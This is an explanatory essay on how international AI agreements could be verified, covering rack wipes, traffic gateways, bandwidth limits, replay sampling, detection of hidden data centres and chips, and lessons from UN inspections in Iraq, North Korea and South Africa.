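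Data centres could avoid much of the delay by keeping disks out of the racks. If wiping each tray then took 43 minutes and all the trays were wiped at once, a daily wipe would take up about 3% of the machines' time, plus the time to reload approved software and models. The trays would have to be wiped at once anyway, because an owner could otherwise move data from one tray to another before it was wiped. Amodo Design has yet to work out how to wipe network switches, which also have memory.

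### Recording and limiting what leaves

A wipe can't erase results that have already left the cluster. Network taps address this by sending the verifier hashes of all traffic entering or leaving the cluster. Each side has reason to distrust equipment built by the other, since the prover could use equipment it built to smuggle data out and the verifier could use equipment it built to steal secrets.

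Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. An optical splitter, a simple component that divides a beam of light, gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier is getting nothing else. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines them so that neither side can choose the result. The gateway also briefly delays data and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the timing of messages could carry information.

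They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. They have not yet tested the complete design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built filtering devices that reach that speed.

A tap at this boundary is meant to keep the results of covert work from leaving the data centre, but it does not directly stop the work itself. It is a serious obstacle if the result is a model with a terabyte of weights, and less useful if the valuable result is small, such as the answer to a single question. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile, and recommend combining the gateway with checks on how busy the chips are. The design also assumes that physical monitoring has ruled out every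 other way of communicating with the machines.

The biggest remaining gap they identify is that the model's own answers could carry hidden information. Honest repeats of the same computation can give slightly different results, and a check that tolerates these differences leaves some room for hidden data. They estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Software that makes computations exactly repeatable could shrink the gap. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has released such software and reports little loss of speed.

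Bandwidth limits restrict how much data can leave a rack, whatever the data contains. They would be most useful at sites that are allowed to run models but not train them. Suppose a rack of 72 chips could send at most 10 MB per second. A busy inference chip produces perhaps 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, so the rack would produce 144,000. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.6 MB per second, well under the limit. Chatbot services currently wrap each token in around 200 bytes of formatting, which would raise the total to about 29 MB per second, so they would have to switch to a more compact format.

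Training a model across many racks requires far more traffic, because the racks have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, a full update is 1 TB, which takes 20 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit link and 28 hours under a limit of 10 MB per second. At that limit, 10,000 such exchanges would take about 32 years. The real slowdown would be smaller, because some training methods compress updates and exchange them less often. It isn't clear how well these methods work for the largest models, and the treaty's parties would have to revisit the limit as the methods improved. A limit this low would also block legitimate services that generate video.

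Wipes and bandwidth limits reinforce each other. If the owner has to wipe a rack every day, a covert project keeps only the progress it has sent out before each wipe, and a limit of 10 MB per second allows less than 0.9 TB per day, including legitimate traffic. Plan A combines the two and would also remove the high-speed network that connects racks during training.

### Replaying a sample

An owner could still present prohibited work as ordinary work. Replay checks such claims by rerunning a random sample of the recorded computations. The owner supplies the original data, along with the model and settings it says it used, and a separate, secure cluster checks whether the result matches the recorded output.

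The prover commits to the records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't alter only those. It also matters who controls the secure cluster. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using a fast chip that the verifier doesn't need to trust, along with a small, simple device that the verifier must trust. The fast chip receives the inputs but not the output that the prover claimed, so it can produce a matching output only by doing the computation. The simple device then compares the two outputs.

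Replaying an entire training run would take as much computation as the original. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that avoids this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. AFTUNE divides the model's layers of calculation into blocks, records the data passing between blocks, and gives the customer hashes of these records. The customer chooses a block and a range of training steps, and a secure enclave recomputes only that part. AFTUNE was designed for customers checking a company's service. Rival governments would be less willing to rely on an enclave, given how often researchers have broken them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that partial replay also needs access to the owner's code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

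The number of replays that a verifier needs is surprisingly small. If a fraction *p* of computations are false and the verifier replays *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of computations makes almost no difference, so 3,000 replays are enough whether a data centre runs a million computations a day or ten billion.

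| Computations replayed | Chance of catching a cheat if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% |

In a data centre with 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the computing equals the output of 200 chips. At 40% utilisation, 200 H100s would take about 200 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 500,000 could complete in 29 days. But false entries that make up 0.1% of the computations could account for more than 0.1% of the computing if a few of them are much larger than the rest. The verifier would have to make larger computations more likely to be selected, or limit the size of each one.

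A size limit would also help the verifier decide whether a program was allowed, since a matching replay shows only that the declared program ran. Answering a question takes at most a few megabytes of input, whereas a training step needs the model's current state, which can run to terabytes. A rule that every recorded computation must start from an approved model and a small input would therefore permit most inference and exclude ordinary training. Video would again be a difficult case.

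The sampling arithmetic also assumes that the records are complete, since the verifier can replay only what the prover has recorded. Baker and colleagues propose that software on the chips issue a signed certificate for each job, stating whether it is training or inference and where in memory the model's weights are. They suggest combining several checks to verify that the owner hasn't deleted or hidden any certificates.

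One check is to account for the chips' time, which *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes among its supporting mechanisms. Replaying the declared work shows how long it should take on a particular chip. If a day's records explain 20 hours, the chip was idle, under repair or doing hidden work for the other four. The more time chips are legitimately idle, the more hidden work this check could miss. If a data centre's chips are normally idle for a third of the day, it could miss up to eight hours of hidden work per chip.

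Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else about it, could remove the need for a cluster that handles the prover's secrets. The prover could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without disclosing the model's weights. The total computing needed may be tolerable because a small sample of answers is enough, although people often dismiss such proofs as impractical because each takes vastly more computing than the answer itself. In the working paper's example, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 803 seconds on one chip, so a chip can make 108 per day. If 100 chips out of 200,000 did nothing else, they would make nearly 11,000 proofs per day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers were false.

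Extrapolating from smaller models, the working paper assumes that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, and the same assurance would need 1,000 chips. Most current systems for such proofs also reveal the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which companies may want to keep secret. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop in May 2026 covered both recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs. It drew over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

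### Chips that no test reaches

All of these methods depend on knowing which machines to check. Even if a test demands the full capacity of the declared chips, a site could divert some of those chips to covert work and still pass if undeclared chips did their share of the test.

The tests that Monfared and colleagues built can't rule out that declared chips are doing other work while outside chips of the same type run the test. They can identify the type of chip that did the work from its characteristic rounding errors, but they can't tell two chips of the same type apart. Short deadlines make outside help harder. With the one-millisecond limit that Amodo Design uses, a helper connected by optical fibre could be at most about 100 km away, and a tap on the site's cables would record the traffic.

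Using undeclared chips to help pass the test doesn't give a covert project any extra computing power. If the owner has *D* declared and *H* undeclared chips, the test takes up *D* chips' worth of computing power and leaves *H* chips' worth for covert work, whichever chips run the test. A full-capacity test of every declared chip at once can therefore reduce a covert project to the equivalent of its undeclared chips while the test lasts, but no further. A pass shows only that the owner has at least *D* chips' worth of computing power, and doesn't reveal how large *H* is.

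Replay has the same limit, because a random sample of declared computations contains nothing from a site that isn't on the list. Three million replays would be no better at finding that site than 3,000. Cankaya and colleagues put preventing undeclared compute "fully outside of the scope" of their work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also leaves out undeclared compute and relies on other methods to track chips. The replay scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* starts from registries that data-centre operators keep of their own chips' work.

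Good tests on declared chips make a covert project more expensive, because it has to find its own chips, buildings and electricity. But the value of additional testing falls quickly. If nearly all of the 200 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's scenario were under replay, 3,000 clean replays, weighted by the size of the computation, would limit disguised work to at most about 200,000 H100-equivalents at 95% confidence. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for what China could hide in undeclared sites is 1.5 million. Ten times as many replays would lower the limit on disguised work to 20,000 but would not change the estimate for undeclared sites.

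## Can pressure force hidden chips into use, and would their use be noticed?

Inspectors may still find undeclared chips if the owner switches them on. Stored in eight-chip servers, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 boxes, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse and need only a dry room and a guard. In use, the same chips draw about 150 megawatts and turn nearly all of it into heat. They also need technicians to make repairs, and the project eventually produces a model that its owner will want to use.

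A verifier might want the owner to start using the chips, since chips stored in a warehouse can stay hidden for years and still be ready for a sudden dash. But most things that make using them more attractive also make it more dangerous for the owner.

### What it costs to leave chips idle

An idle chip earns nothing. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, 500,000 chips on the lawful market would bring in about $8.8 billion a year, before electricity and other costs. A company would find it hard to give up that income, but a large state might think the loss reasonable if it wanted to keep the chips as insurance.

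The owner of hidden chips loses income only if there is a lawful market for them. A reader replying to a post by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) argued that a halt to AI development would leave drug cartels plenty of useless chips to collect. MIRI answered that its draft agreement would let people run today's models on monitored chips, so demand would remain strong, though weaker than now. A stricter ban would make hidden chips cheaper to keep, because their owner would have no lawful income to give up.

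Stored chips also fall behind newer ones, which matters to an owner who wants to keep up with rivals. But an owner who wants to train one particular dangerous model may gain by waiting, because better algorithms reduce the computation required. If that requirement halves every year, waiting two years would shorten the 29-day run on 500,000 H100-equivalents to about 7 days, leaving less time for anyone to notice the heat.

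MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to shrink because chips burn out with time and use, though it knows of no good estimate of how long this takes. This applies more to running chips than to stored ones, so the owner has another reason to wait before using them.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

A simple condition, offered as an illustration and not taken from the literature, describes the owner's choice in any given month. The owner runs the chips if

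*G* > *h* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from a month of use, *h* is the chance that use leads to discovery that month, and *L* is the loss if it does. This is a monthly version of the covert adversary's calculation in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. If discovery would cost the owner the equivalent of $100 billion and the monthly chance is 1%, the owner runs the chips when a month of use is worth more than $1 billion.

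Pressure can change all three quantities. The numbers below are invented to show how, with *G* and *L* in billions of dollars.

| Situation | *G* | *h* | *L* | *h* × *L* | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful chips are plentiful | 2 | 1% | 100 | 1 | Run |
| The agreement tightens limits on lawful compute | 4 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Store |
| A rival pulls ahead | 8 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Run |
| A crisis brings the agreement close to collapse | 20 | 5% | 40 | 2 | Run |

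Tighter limits on lawful compute make hidden chips more valuable, because their owner can do things that nobody else can. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that cutting off access to compute strengthens the incentive to get around the restriction. But tight limits also make running chips easier to spot, because any large cluster outside the licensed sites is then a violation. In the second row, the owner puts the chips back into storage even though the gain from running them doubles.

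A rival's lead raises the gain from using hidden chips without making discovery more likely. But a verifier could exploit this only by getting ahead or pretending to, and either would encourage the race that the agreement was meant to stop. A crisis has the strongest effect, because an owner who expects war or the end of the agreement anyway has much less to fear from sanctions, so *L* falls while *G* rises. A verifier would therefore be especially reluctant to create the pressures most likely to bring the chips into use.

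Nobody appears to have proposed this kind of pressure as a verification method. None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare includes it. The nearest idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, is to offer incentives, such as subsidised electricity, for declaring hidden chips. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* lists finding further ways to "prevent, deter, or detect covert projects" as future work.

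There is good reason to doubt that pressure would reliably expose hidden chips. An owner who knows the chance of discovery will run the chips only if it is low, so the verifier will probably see nothing whether or not they run. Pressure exposes the chips mainly when the owner underestimates the risk, perhaps because the verifier has kept a detection method secret. But a secret method does little to deter the owner from running the chips, and a verifier who can't find them may be content to keep them switched off.

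### From a monthly risk to a total

Unlike someone who attacks a system openly and can try again after each failure, a covert project has to stay hidden every month. If its chance of being discovered each month is *h*, independent of other months, its chance of being discovered within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Length of project | 1% a month | 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 5% |
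| 12 months | 11% | 46% |
| 24 months | 21% | 71% |
| 10 years | 70% | 99.8% |

How much protection this gives depends on how long the project must run. A single training run that 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish in a month would face only the chance of detection in the first row. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would put it in the last row, where even weak monitoring is likely to detect it.

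The formula treats each month as an independent chance of detection, which overstates the verifier's odds. A satellite that misses a well-hidden site in January will probably miss it in February for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the site is undetectable, and otherwise a 10% chance of finding it each month. The chance of finding it in the first month is still 5%, but the chance over 24 months is only 46%, and it can never exceed 50%.

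Nobody has published measured monthly rates for hidden data centres. Researchers have mostly studied which sizes of site stand out from ordinary buildings.

### Cooling, heat and electricity

Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. It would need tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

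Koopmanschap and Barten use as evidence a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They conclude that if someone were, verifiers couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

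Finding a site doesn't show how many chips it holds. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the public search by Epoch AI, which estimates a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. The real figure can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on fan speed. Epoch also warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its search had located sites with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

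Cooling towers are visible whether or not the chips are running. An owner who wants to start quickly has to build the site beforehand, so the risk of discovery may begin years before the first computation. Waiting to build would delay use of the stockpile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "breakout time", the time a state would need to build covert data centres, as an open research question. A verifier needs an answer to know how much warning it would get. An owner could shorten the delay by building a site for a lawful purpose, such as cryptocurrency mining, and moving the chips in later.

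Infrared cameras can show whether a site is running by detecting its heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider them particularly promising because the heat is hard to mask, but note that an owner could put the site underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues find that heat would probably reveal an underwater data centre only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones may work better, if the parties agree to host them. Underground sites are easier to maintain than underwater ones, and builders can pass the digging off as mining or civil engineering, but the finished site may be easier to detect.

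Power lines can also reveal a data centre. MIRI's draft treaty notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, and considers it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried lines. Electricity records can help too, because a data centre's load is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, though this is likely an undercount because it misses some company and Chinese sites. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads, and a 100-kilowatt site would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

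Electricity records are useful only if the verifier can trust them, and a suspected state may own the electricity company. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier might obtain the data by espionage, but warn that an owner could put the data centre inside a power station. A 10-megawatt site would use only 1% of the output of a 1,000-megawatt plant, which could easily pass for a small loss of efficiency. A 500-megawatt site would use half the output, which would be much harder to explain.

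Pressure could make electricity data more informative. If the verifier knows when a limit tightened and has earlier records for comparison, it can look for loads that first appeared in the following months. This would rule out most old factories and mines. The chips' owner could respond by waiting or by raising the load gradually.

### Purchases, repairs and staff

The records most useful for finding a new stockpile may show nothing recent if the owner already has the chips. Wasil and colleagues propose watching customs data for surges of AI hardware and having banks flag unusual purchases. An owner can avoid these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips, and smuggling into China suggests that many chips would go undetected.

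Running the chips requires other purchases, such as transformers, generators, chillers and network equipment. Hospitals and factories buy these too, so an investigator would have to notice the combination. Running the chips also requires repairs. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 failures a day. The owner could strip parts from stored machines, but somebody would still have to fit them. Teague and colleagues think maintenance of an underwater site might be clearly detectable even if the site itself is not.

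Any technician might also talk to an inspector. Researchers may be easier to watch because there are fewer of them. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and believes that a few hundred people are critical to progress. One of its researchers guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. A verifier could track these people and ask what anyone who disappeared from public work was doing. But a covert project may recruit people the verifier isn't tracking, and MIRI acknowledges that verification would become harder once AI systems can do the research.

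### Training across thousands of small sites

An owner can avoid most of these physical signs by not building a large site. In distributed training, many small groups of chips each work on a different part of the training data and combine their results over the internet. This is normally slow, because a full update for a trillion-parameter model takes over five minutes to send on a 25-gigabit link. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 398* that a DeepMind method makes such training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. If that saving held for a model of this size, a 250-megabit connection, which many homes have, could send the update in the same time.

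*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly for this reason. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found a related loophole in MIRI's own draft treaty, which required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Training across many smaller clusters was already illegal, but an owner could place thousands of chips in nodes below the limit and, if an inspector found one, deny that it was part of anything larger.

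MIRI built a simulator that extrapolates results from published training experiments to much larger networks. The simulations led MIRI to add a memory limit, so any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, also has to be registered. A node needs enough memory to hold its share of the model, and older chips often have a lot of memory for their speed. An A100, the H100's predecessor, has up to 80 GB but less than a third of the speed. The original rule would have allowed an unregistered node of about 50 A100s, with 4,000 GB between them, while the new one allows 16.

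According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. The extra nodes probably matter more, since a state could afford twice the cost. For illustration, suppose each node has a 1 in 200,000 chance of exposing the network in any month, through a curious landlord or an unhappy technician. A network of 4,000 nodes would then have about a 2% chance of discovery each month and a 38% chance over 24 months. With 20,000 nodes, these chances rise to about 10% and 91%.

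This assumes that finding one node exposes the rest. MIRI thinks inspectors might find evidence linking a node to the network, though the owner could make this difficult with VPNs (which disguise where traffic is going) and misleading data. MIRI concludes that an evader is highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, because it would need technicians to visit each of tens of thousands of nodes. That seems right for a company or a criminal group, but a state could put the nodes in army bases, universities and telephone exchanges, where the staff already work for it and a few extra servers attract no attention. MIRI's post also only summarizes a forthcoming report, and its simulations extend to networks much larger than anyone has tried.

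### Working backwards from a finished model

A hidden stockpile might also show itself through what it produces. If a company releases a model that its declared chips couldn't have trained in the time available, it must have had others. The calculation uses a rule of thumb for training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

For each token, the model needs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust its weights. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token, which in some designs are a small fraction of the total.

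The best-known attempt to infer hidden chips in this way concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and would have cost $5.6 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. V3 performed about as well as leading American models that had reportedly cost far more. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because of US export controls.

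The declared chips could have done the work. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the declared chips could have performed at most 10²⁵ in the reported time. This implies utilisation of about 33%, which is normal for a large run. Anyone can check the parameter count in the published weights, but the token count is DeepSeek's own claim and can't be determined from the finished model.

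DeepSeek also said its figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It could therefore have used 2,048 chips for that run and owned many more. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but thought only around 10,000 were H100s. Many of the others were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules at the time. Nvidia later said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

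A good, cheap model had other possible explanations. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued at the time that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in training costs. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have let DeepSeek benefit from computing that OpenAI had paid for. Better algorithms, another company's outputs and hidden chips can all lead to the same model, and outsiders had no way to tell how much each had contributed.

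A verifier could infer only so much about a whole country from the models it produces. If the compute needed for a given model is uncertain by a factor of two, so is the estimate of the chips that trained it. In a country with 2 million declared H100-equivalents, a hidden stockpile of 500,000 would add only 25%, well within that error. Models would be more useful evidence under an agreement that banned all large training runs, because a new frontier model would then be evidence of a violation however many chips it had taken, unless its owner could show that it was trained before the ban.

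A similar calculation works for AI services. If a busy chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, it produces about 173 million a day, so a company that sells a trillion tokens a day needs at least 5,800 such chips. If it has declared only 2,000, it is renting the rest, hiding them or running a much more efficient model. This check is possible because a commercial service has to show its output to customers. A government that secretly trained a model to find weaknesses in its rivals' computer networks would have no reason to sell access to it, and the victims of an attack might never learn that AI was involved.

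## Can surprise inspections make a hider give itself away?

A covert project that sells nothing may leave few traces outside its buildings, so a verifier will want the right to enter them. Arriving without warning could also make people with something to hide rush to move it. The United Nations relied on this tactic in Iraq in the 1990s, and the results are the best evidence of how useful it is to provoke such a reaction.

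After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes inspection powers that few states would accept unless they had lost a war. Inspectors could visit any site, declared or not, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Iraq bore the burden of proof, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Council tied the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's compliance.

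### Lorries at the back gate

David Kay, who led the IAEA's team in Iraq in June 1991, describes a surprise inspection in *What It Took*, a set of PBS Frontline interviews. For the first week he told the Iraqis a day ahead where he wanted to go. They kept him out, and the material disappeared. He then turned up unannounced at a military base. The commander had no orders to admit him, but let four inspectors climb a 50-metre water tower just inside the gate. About 90 seconds into their video, a line of tank transporters drove out of the back of the base carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of the inspectors who chased them, but the inspectors kept their photographs.

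Before this, senior IAEA officials had wanted to declare Iraq compliant, because the first mission had found everything Iraq said it had. The second mission succeeded because the machines were on the base, were too big to hide indoors, and were taken out while someone was filming. Luck played a part too, since photo analysts had told Kay that the base had no rear exit, and a calmer base commander would have kept the inspectors off the tower.

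In September Kay's team went to a building in Baghdad where, according to a defector, Iraq was collecting its nuclear documents. One of the papers the team seized was an order, written two weeks earlier, to clear the building because Kay was coming. The security chief had written on the order that he couldn't clear it in time. Iraqi forces held the 43 inspectors in the car park for days, but the inspectors got out documents that described work on a bomb. Kay thinks they succeeded because the Security Council was united behind them.

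Surprise visits exposed much less of the other weapons programmes. In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of those programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large cache of documents. UNSCOM admitted in a report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. By 1997 UNSCOM had sent 3,000 experts on hundreds of missions, on a budget of $30 million to $40 million a year. Inspectors told the Christian Science Monitor, in *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit*, that most of what they found came from slow work through factories and files.

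### Shaking the tree

In 1996 UNSCOM began provoking the Iraqis into reacting, using a method it called Shake the Tree. As the journalist Barton Gellman explains to Frontline, inspectors drove openly towards a sensitive site while others secretly watched and listened. American U-2 aircraft and satellites photographed the surroundings, and scanners inside Iraq recorded the security services' short-range encrypted radio traffic. UNSCOM worked with the United States, Britain and Israel to intercept the traffic, and specialists then broke the codes. Even on encrypted channels the Iraqis used code words, such as "eagle" for a missile.

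The method revealed a good deal about the organisation doing the hiding. UNSCOM learned that the traffic police along its routes were reporting its movements to the intelligence services. But the Iraqis also learned from the inspections. When the inspector Scott Ritter drove up to one security headquarters, the lights went out, and he found men at clean desks with empty folders who said they registered marriages. The Washington Institute, a think tank, reported that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, so a delay of a few weeks could make a lead worthless. A former inspector writing in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, recalled that inspectors stopped finding much after 1995 as they ran out of defectors and good intelligence.

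The biggest find of this period shows how hard a reaction can be to interpret. In September 1997 the microbiologist Diane Seaman entered a laboratory by the back stairs, ran into two security men leaving with briefcases, and took the cases. The papers inside came from the Special Security Organization, which both protected Saddam and directed the concealment. They mentioned "biological activity" and gas gangrene, a disease that Iraq had worked on as a weapon. Ritter took this as evidence of a weapons programme. However, the bacterium that causes gas gangrene is also a common cause of food poisoning, Gellman describes the site as a food laboratory, and Saddam's bodyguards had good reason to test his food.

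UNSCOM drew a stronger conclusion from Iraq's behaviour as a whole. The UK Iraq Inquiry's chapter *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* quotes UNSCOM's view that inspectors with full access were "highly likely" to discover forbidden items, and that Iraq's efforts to block them tended to confirm this. Yet the search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq was hiding things from UNSCOM in the late 1990s, but they included Saddam's personal security arrangements.

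A reaction changes the odds that a stockpile exists by a factor of

P(reaction if there is a stockpile) ÷ P(reaction if there is none)

Suppose a state with a stockpile would react to a visit 90% of the time, and a secretive state without one would react 60% of the time. A reaction would then multiply the odds of a stockpile by only 1.5, raising a 50% suspicion to 60%. The calutrons were far better evidence because the inspectors photographed the forbidden objects as well as the panicked reaction.

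The method also wore out political support for inspections. Mylroie (1998), in *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons*, a newsletter hostile to the Clinton administration, describes how Iraq kept inspectors out of a site altogether in June 1996. Without American backing for a confrontation, UNSCOM's chairman settled for an agreement on access. She also cites Washington Post reporting that the United States deliberately slowed the most contentious searches in spring 1998 because each refusal brought it closer to a war it had not chosen. Iraq stopped the inspections that August, the United States and Britain bombed it in December, and inspectors did not return for almost four years.

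Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies turned out to be partly true. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Any government asked to admit inspectors to its AI data centres can cite this episode.

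### North Korea's plutonium

Chemical evidence gave North Korea away in 1992. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped laboratory surfaces for traces of dust.

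Plutonium carries a clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After *t* years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The North Korean samples had several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also didn't match the plutonium that it was supposed to have come from. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it admitted, but the samples couldn't show how much or where it was.

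To find out, the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared in American satellite images and that it believed held nuclear waste. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection, a power it had never used against an unwilling state. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the samples that would have revealed the reactor's history. The United States considered bombing the site before the two governments agreed that October to freeze the reactor. The agreement postponed the question of the missing plutonium, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

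Exposing the lie was therefore much easier than finding out what it concealed. The method would also be hard to copy for AI, since nobody has found anything in a chip or a model's weights that ages at a known rate and records what the owner did. A verifier would need logs made at the time, and the operator of an undeclared site has no reason to keep honest ones.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. IAEA inspectors then had to check whether its declaration of nuclear material was complete, and for more than a year they had no official admission that the bombs had existed. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs in March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of the technical documents about them.

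The inspectors worked mainly from the enrichment plant's daily operating records. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched part and a large depleted part, and the uranium-235 in the two should add up to the amount that went in. At first the sums didn't match. The calculation is sensitive to small errors, since an error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium amounts to 10 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors went back through years of records to explain the difference. They also interviewed staff and visited places that South Africa hadn't declared, including the test shafts it had drilled in the Kalahari desert. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the declaration was incomplete.

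That careful wording fell short of proof that nothing was missing. Other governments accepted it because South Africa had let inspectors go where they asked and because disarming made sense under its new policy. The check took about two years of work and a great deal of disclosure, but it caused no crisis, and nobody had to force South Africa to disclose anything.

### Iraq without the weapons

Iraq tried to prove the same kind of claim ten years later and failed. Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 under a new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix. By March 2003 they had carried out 731 unannounced inspections at 411 sites. Blix told the Security Council that access was almost always prompt and that he had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where his teams were going.

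The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads and a missile that slightly exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy under supervision. They found no stockpile. MERIP (2003), a Middle East research organisation, noted in January that inspectors had visited every site that the United States and Britain had named as a possible weapons factory.

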